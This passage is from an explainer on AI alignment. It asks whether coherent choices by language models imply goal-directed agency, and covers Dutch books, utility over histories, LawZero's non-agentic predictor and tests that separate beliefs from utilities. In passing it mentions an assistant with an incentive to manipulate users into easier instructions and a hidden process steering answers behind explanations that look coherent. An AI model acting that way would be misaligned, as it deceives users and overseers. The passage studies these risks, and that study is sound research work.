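Even if incoherence leads to losses, an incoherent agent may not object to them. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has asked what reason such an agent would have to become more coherent. Suppose someone considers an apple worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. They are as willing to buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, losing a dollar, as they are to buy at $1 and sell at $2. Their valuations imply that $1 is as good as $2, so they have no clear reason to regret the lost dollar. By their own standards, becoming less coherent could look as good as becoming more coherent.

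Training can change a system whether or not the system has a reason to change. If developers score a system by its results, they will tend to select against behaviour that wastes resources by going in circles. For probabilities, Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to reward a model for accurate forecasts. The model's arbitrage violations fell on the benchmark by Paleka and colleagues, although the training didn't target consistency.

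This is good evidence that training for accuracy can make probabilities more coherent as a side effect. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because a preference for a kayak over a horse can't be checked against events the way a forecast can. Training would have to make preferences more coherent in some other way, such as by rewarding success on long tasks where conflicting choices undo one another.

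Coherent choices can also be hard to compute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Camara (2022), who showed that for many utility functions no efficient procedure can make choices that comply with the axioms. For example, someone might value road networks by whether a short enough route passes through every town, and checking this on a large map can take an impractical amount of computation. A capable system with limited computing power may therefore do better with rules of thumb that sometimes contradict each other.

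### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection, this one to step 4. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history, yet the robot isn't trying to achieve anything. The same construction works for any behaviour, including doing nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states that coherence can't logically require goal-directed behaviour, because it is consistent with any behaviour.

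This doesn't make the coherence tests trivial, because testers decide in advance what counts as the same option. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse, the horse over a bicycle, and the bicycle over the kayak. No utility function over the three gifts fits these choices. But one would fit if "a kayak when the alternative is a horse" and "a kayak when the alternative is a bicycle" counted as different outcomes, so the test can detect incoherence only if the tester rules out such distinctions.

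Step 4 needs a similar limit on what the utility function is about. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to histories of actions. If the utility instead depends only on some lasting feature of the world, such as the number of people in poverty, maximising it is much closer to agency, because it means finding whatever actions reduce poverty and changing those actions when circumstances change.

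Defenders of the argument reply that training will supply this limit, because a system rewarded for results has no reason to develop a preference for going round in circles, even though some utility function would favour this. They may be right, but this is an empirical claim about what training produces rather than a theorem. Developers can also reward a system for how it acts, or restrict the actions it considers. A chess program may consider only legal moves and still play far better than any person. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments point to a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that such behaviour is logically necessary.

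Another response to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximiser. The twitching robot can be predicted with the rule "it will twitch again", which is much shorter than a model of the whole world with a utility function. A chess program's moves are much easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

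Under this proposal, the functions in *Utility Engineering* have some significance, since 1,000 fitted numbers predict choices between the outcomes in 124,750 pairs. But they compactly describe answers to only one kind of question. To count as evidence of agency, they would also have to be the best way to predict what the model does in other tasks.

Shah objected that this standard depends on the observer. Many people without technical training understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but this doesn't make laptops dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that the proposal is little help with a new system. To find out whether a utility function best predicts the system's behaviour, we would already need to know much of that behaviour, and could then check it directly for whatever worried us.

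### Coherent systems without goals

A table of numbers can be coherent. Suppose a weather table gives probabilities of 0.3 for rain on both days of a weekend, 0.2 for rain on Saturday only, 0.1 for rain on Sunday only and 0.4 for no rain. A short program can answer any question about which days it will rain by adding the relevant entries. It gives 0.5 for rain on Saturday and 0.6 for rain on at least one day, and no bettor can build a Dutch book against its probabilities.

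A table can pass preference tests just as easily, even though it does nothing except answer questions. A spreadsheet could list a number for each of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and return whichever of two outcomes has the higher number. Its choices would contain no cycles. If it also valued each lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers, it would have the expected utility property.

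LawZero's proposed predictor, part of a design called Scientist AI, is an attempt to build a capable system of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives a question and returns a probability. Training moves its answers towards the probabilities that Bayesian reasoning gives for a fixed set of data, and penalises inconsistencies among the answers. It never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses an answer. An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes the system as not goal-directed because it doesn't act to move its environment towards a preferred state.

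The predictor would still need to understand agents to predict them. To keep it from imitating them, the designers would convert most training text into records of who said what. For example, "the bridge is safe" would become "this engineer wrote that the bridge is safe", and the predictor would separately estimate the probability that the bridge is safe. A written plea not to be switched off would become evidence about its author, rather than an example for the predictor to follow.

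Nobody knows yet whether training would produce a predictor without goals. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that both numbers are small, but their argument is theoretical. They specify what converting the text must achieve but don't give an algorithm for doing it. They acknowledge that a hidden process inside the network might steer important answers while producing explanations that look coherent.

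A coherence score couldn't show whether a system is an agent. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the consistency that LawZero trains for, without that training. Developers build models like these to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A system designed to have no goals could therefore get the same score as one that people use as an agent.

### Training a model to be coherent

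Developers can also train models directly for coherence. Andrews proposes three penalties, each based on a theorem. The first is the profit from the best Dutch book against a model's probabilities. The second is 1 minus the CCEI of its purchases. The third measures how far its purchases under uncertainty are from fitting one set of beliefs and one utility function. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers and add the resulting penalty to the training objective.

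None of the penalties specifies the model's objective. A model that consistently chooses to reduce poverty and one that consistently chooses to increase it can both have a penalty of zero. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals.

Such training would also weaken coherence as evidence of agency. If a developer has trained a model to give consistent answers, consistent answers show that the training worked. This also applies, to a lesser degree, to models trained on human judgments. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, training on noisy human comparisons made a model's choices more transitive. Anyone inferring goals from coherence has to rule out this explanation first.

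### Goals without coherence

People pursue goals while violating the axioms. Someone can save for ten years to buy a house and still choose in the Allais problem in a way that no expected utility function explains. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments that found incomplete preferences in people, and gives the example of a choice between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom. Someone may be unable to rank these options and still work hard towards whichever they choose.

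An AI system might also pursue goals that are coherent only within a single task. A coding assistant could make a program faster for one user, then make another program easier to read but slower. A single utility function would describe the combined choices poorly, even though the assistant pursued a clear goal in each task.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that this kind of incoherence could be useful. An assistant that valued success equally in every task and could compare all tasks on one scale would have an incentive to persuade users to give it easier instructions. It would have no such incentive if its preferences were complete within each task but had gaps between tasks. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into large systems. But the proposal implies that a model with a low coherence score across contexts may still have goals within each one,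 and that the low score isn't always a fault.

### Three explanations for a coherent language model

If a language model's choices fit a utility function well, there are at least three possible reasons.

The model may have goals of its own, in the sense that lasting preferences inside the network cause both its answers and its other behaviour.

A language model that gives coherent answers may be playing a character, the assistant, which post-training selects from the many characters a base model can write as. The coherent preferences would then belong to the assistant, and the model might not share them, just as a novelist might not share a character's preferences.

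A model that gives coherent answers may be using its knowledge of what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that language models seem to learn how people use evaluative words such as "helpful" by imitating human text. A model with this knowledge could rank outcomes sensibly without preferring any of them, much as an estate agent can rank houses by what buyers will pay.

The explanations lead to different predictions.

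| Test | Goals of its own | A character | Knowledge of human valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Same ranking if the goals came from pretraining, none if they came later | Ranking depends on the author that the text suggests | A ranking much like the assistant's, if the prompt asks what people value |
| Rewording | Ranking survives if the reasons for choosing stay the same | Ranking survives while the model still answers as the assistant | Ranking survives while the question concerns the same people's values |
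| Persona | Answers may change, but behaviour still serves the original goals | Answers and behaviour both change | Answers change to match what the model knows about such people |
| Other tasks | Preferences affect anything that could bring about the outcome, including effort | Preferences affect behaviour where the character would let them | Preferences affect only tasks that call for a judgment of value |

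The evidence so far doesn't show which of the three explanations is right. Ajayi and colleagues reported a low score for one base model, which fits the character explanation, but their statistics for that model conflict. Llama 3.3 70B gave different rankings when it answered as different politicians, but under all three explanations, a persona could change a model's answers. To tell the explanations apart, testers would have to check whether the persona also changes what the model does when nobody asks about its preferences.

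Transfer tests are more informative. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better for causes they preferred, which is evidence against strong goals that guide everything a model does. The giraffe estimates reported by Betley and colleagues are evidence against the explanation that models merely know which causes people favour, because that knowledge gives a model no reason to change its estimate of how many spots giraffes have.

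Both results could come from an assistant whose character is to try equally hard for everyone but sometimes let its sympathies affect its judgment. But someone can describe a character that fits almost any behaviour, just as they can construct a utility function over histories that fits it. To test the explanation fairly, researchers would have to describe the assistant's character before seeing the results, perhaps using the developer's description of how it should behave.

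A tester could examine whether a model is reporting human valuations by asking about each pair of outcomes in two separate requests, one for the model's own preference and one for what most people would prefer. If the two rankings were almost identical, knowledge of human values could explain both. Where they differed, the tester could check which better predicts the model's advice or its choices during a task.

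The explanations are also compatible. Bengio and colleagues suggest that pretraining on human text may lead models to imitate human drives, and that post-training then rewards answers for their effect on evaluators. In that case, a drive that began as part of a character could influence most of what a model does. If the assistant character controlled the model's behaviour in every situation, the difference between the character's goals and the model's own would matter little in practice.

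### Recovering beliefs and utilities together

Economists and philosophers often define a Bayesian agent as one whose choices fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. Testing whether an agent meets this definition requires recovering both from the same choices, because many combinations can explain a single decision. Suppose someone carries an umbrella, and staying dry has a utility of 0. They might give rain a probability of 0.2 and getting wet a utility of −10, or give rain a probability of 0.4 and getting wet a utility of −5. Either way, the expected utility of going without an umbrella is −2, so we can't tell from this choice which pair they hold.

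In a 1926 essay, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to separate the two. It starts with an event the subject doesn't care about, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose the subject prefers a holiday to a book, but doesn't mind whether it gets the holiday on heads and the book on tails, or the reverse. Then it must treat heads and tails as equally likely.

The tester can now use the coin to measure utilities, setting the book's utility at 0 and the holiday's at 1. If a bicycle for certain is exactly as good as the coin gamble between the book and the holiday, the bicycle has utility 0.5. If a tent for certain is as good as a coin gamble between the bicycle and the holiday, the tent has utility 0.75.

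The tester can then use these utilities to work out other probabilities. If the subject finds getting the tent for certain just as good as getting the holiday if it rains tomorrow and the book if it doesn't, it must give rain a probability of 0.75. The tester never asks for a probability. Savage later proved a general theorem of this kind, with axioms that apply to every act an agent could conceivably choose.

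The method works only if the value of a prize doesn't depend on the event. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) explains that this assumption, called state-independence, lets theorists split expected utility into separate probabilities and utilities. Suppose someone thinks rain has a probability of 1/2, but small sums of money are worth twice as much to them when it rains because they need a taxi. Their bets would look like those of someone who gives rain a probability of 2/3 and values money equally in all weather.

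Most tests of language models measure probabilities and utilities separately, asking for one and fitting the other to a different set of answers. A model could pass both kinds of test without using its stated probabilities when it chooses. Andrews cites an earlier study of this problem by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models' stated beliefs didn't fully explain their decisions. The implicit lotteries in *Utility Engineering* connect beliefs and utilities more closely, but Andrews notes that the study didn't test whether a single set of beliefs and utilities explains the choices. In August 2026, he wrote that no one seemed to have run a revealed preference test of this kind on a language model.

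He recommends Echenique and Saito's ticket test and measures the size of any conflict with an index, E. In the earlier example, no probability of rain could explain both purchases if the buyer dislikes risk. The subject bought 5 rain tickets and 4 dry ones when rain tickets cost twice as much, but 5 rain tickets and 8 dry ones when the prices were equal. The tester multiplies the larger number in each pair by a factor that starts at 1 and falls until the conflict disappears. At 0.8, the first pair becomes 4 and 4, so that purchase no longer shows that the subject wanted more rain tickets than dry ones. E is therefore 0.8, and the penalty, 1 − E, is 0.2.

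A tester could then ask the model for the probability of rain in a separate request. A stated number within the range that fits its purchases is evidence that the same belief guides both. If the purchases fit some probability but not the stated one, the model's choices are coherent but its report doesn't describe them.

A model could also fail a coherence test for a defensible reason. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues, who found that language models avoid gambles with unknown probabilities, as many people do. Such a model might pay less than 50 cents for a ticket on rain and less than 50 cents for one on dry weather, because the chance of rain is unknown. No single probability fits both prices if the model is neutral about ordinary risk, but some theorists consider such caution reasonable. Weaker tests allow for it by letting the subject consider several probabilities and choose according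 to the worst case.

The ticket test would still rely on artificial purchases, and a model might pass by working out what a sensible investor would buy. To make this less likely, a tester could give the model a longer task that requires it to decide which information to pay for and which risks to take. If the probabilities and utilities recovered from the purchases also predicted those decisions, they would describe more than the model's answers on the ticket test.
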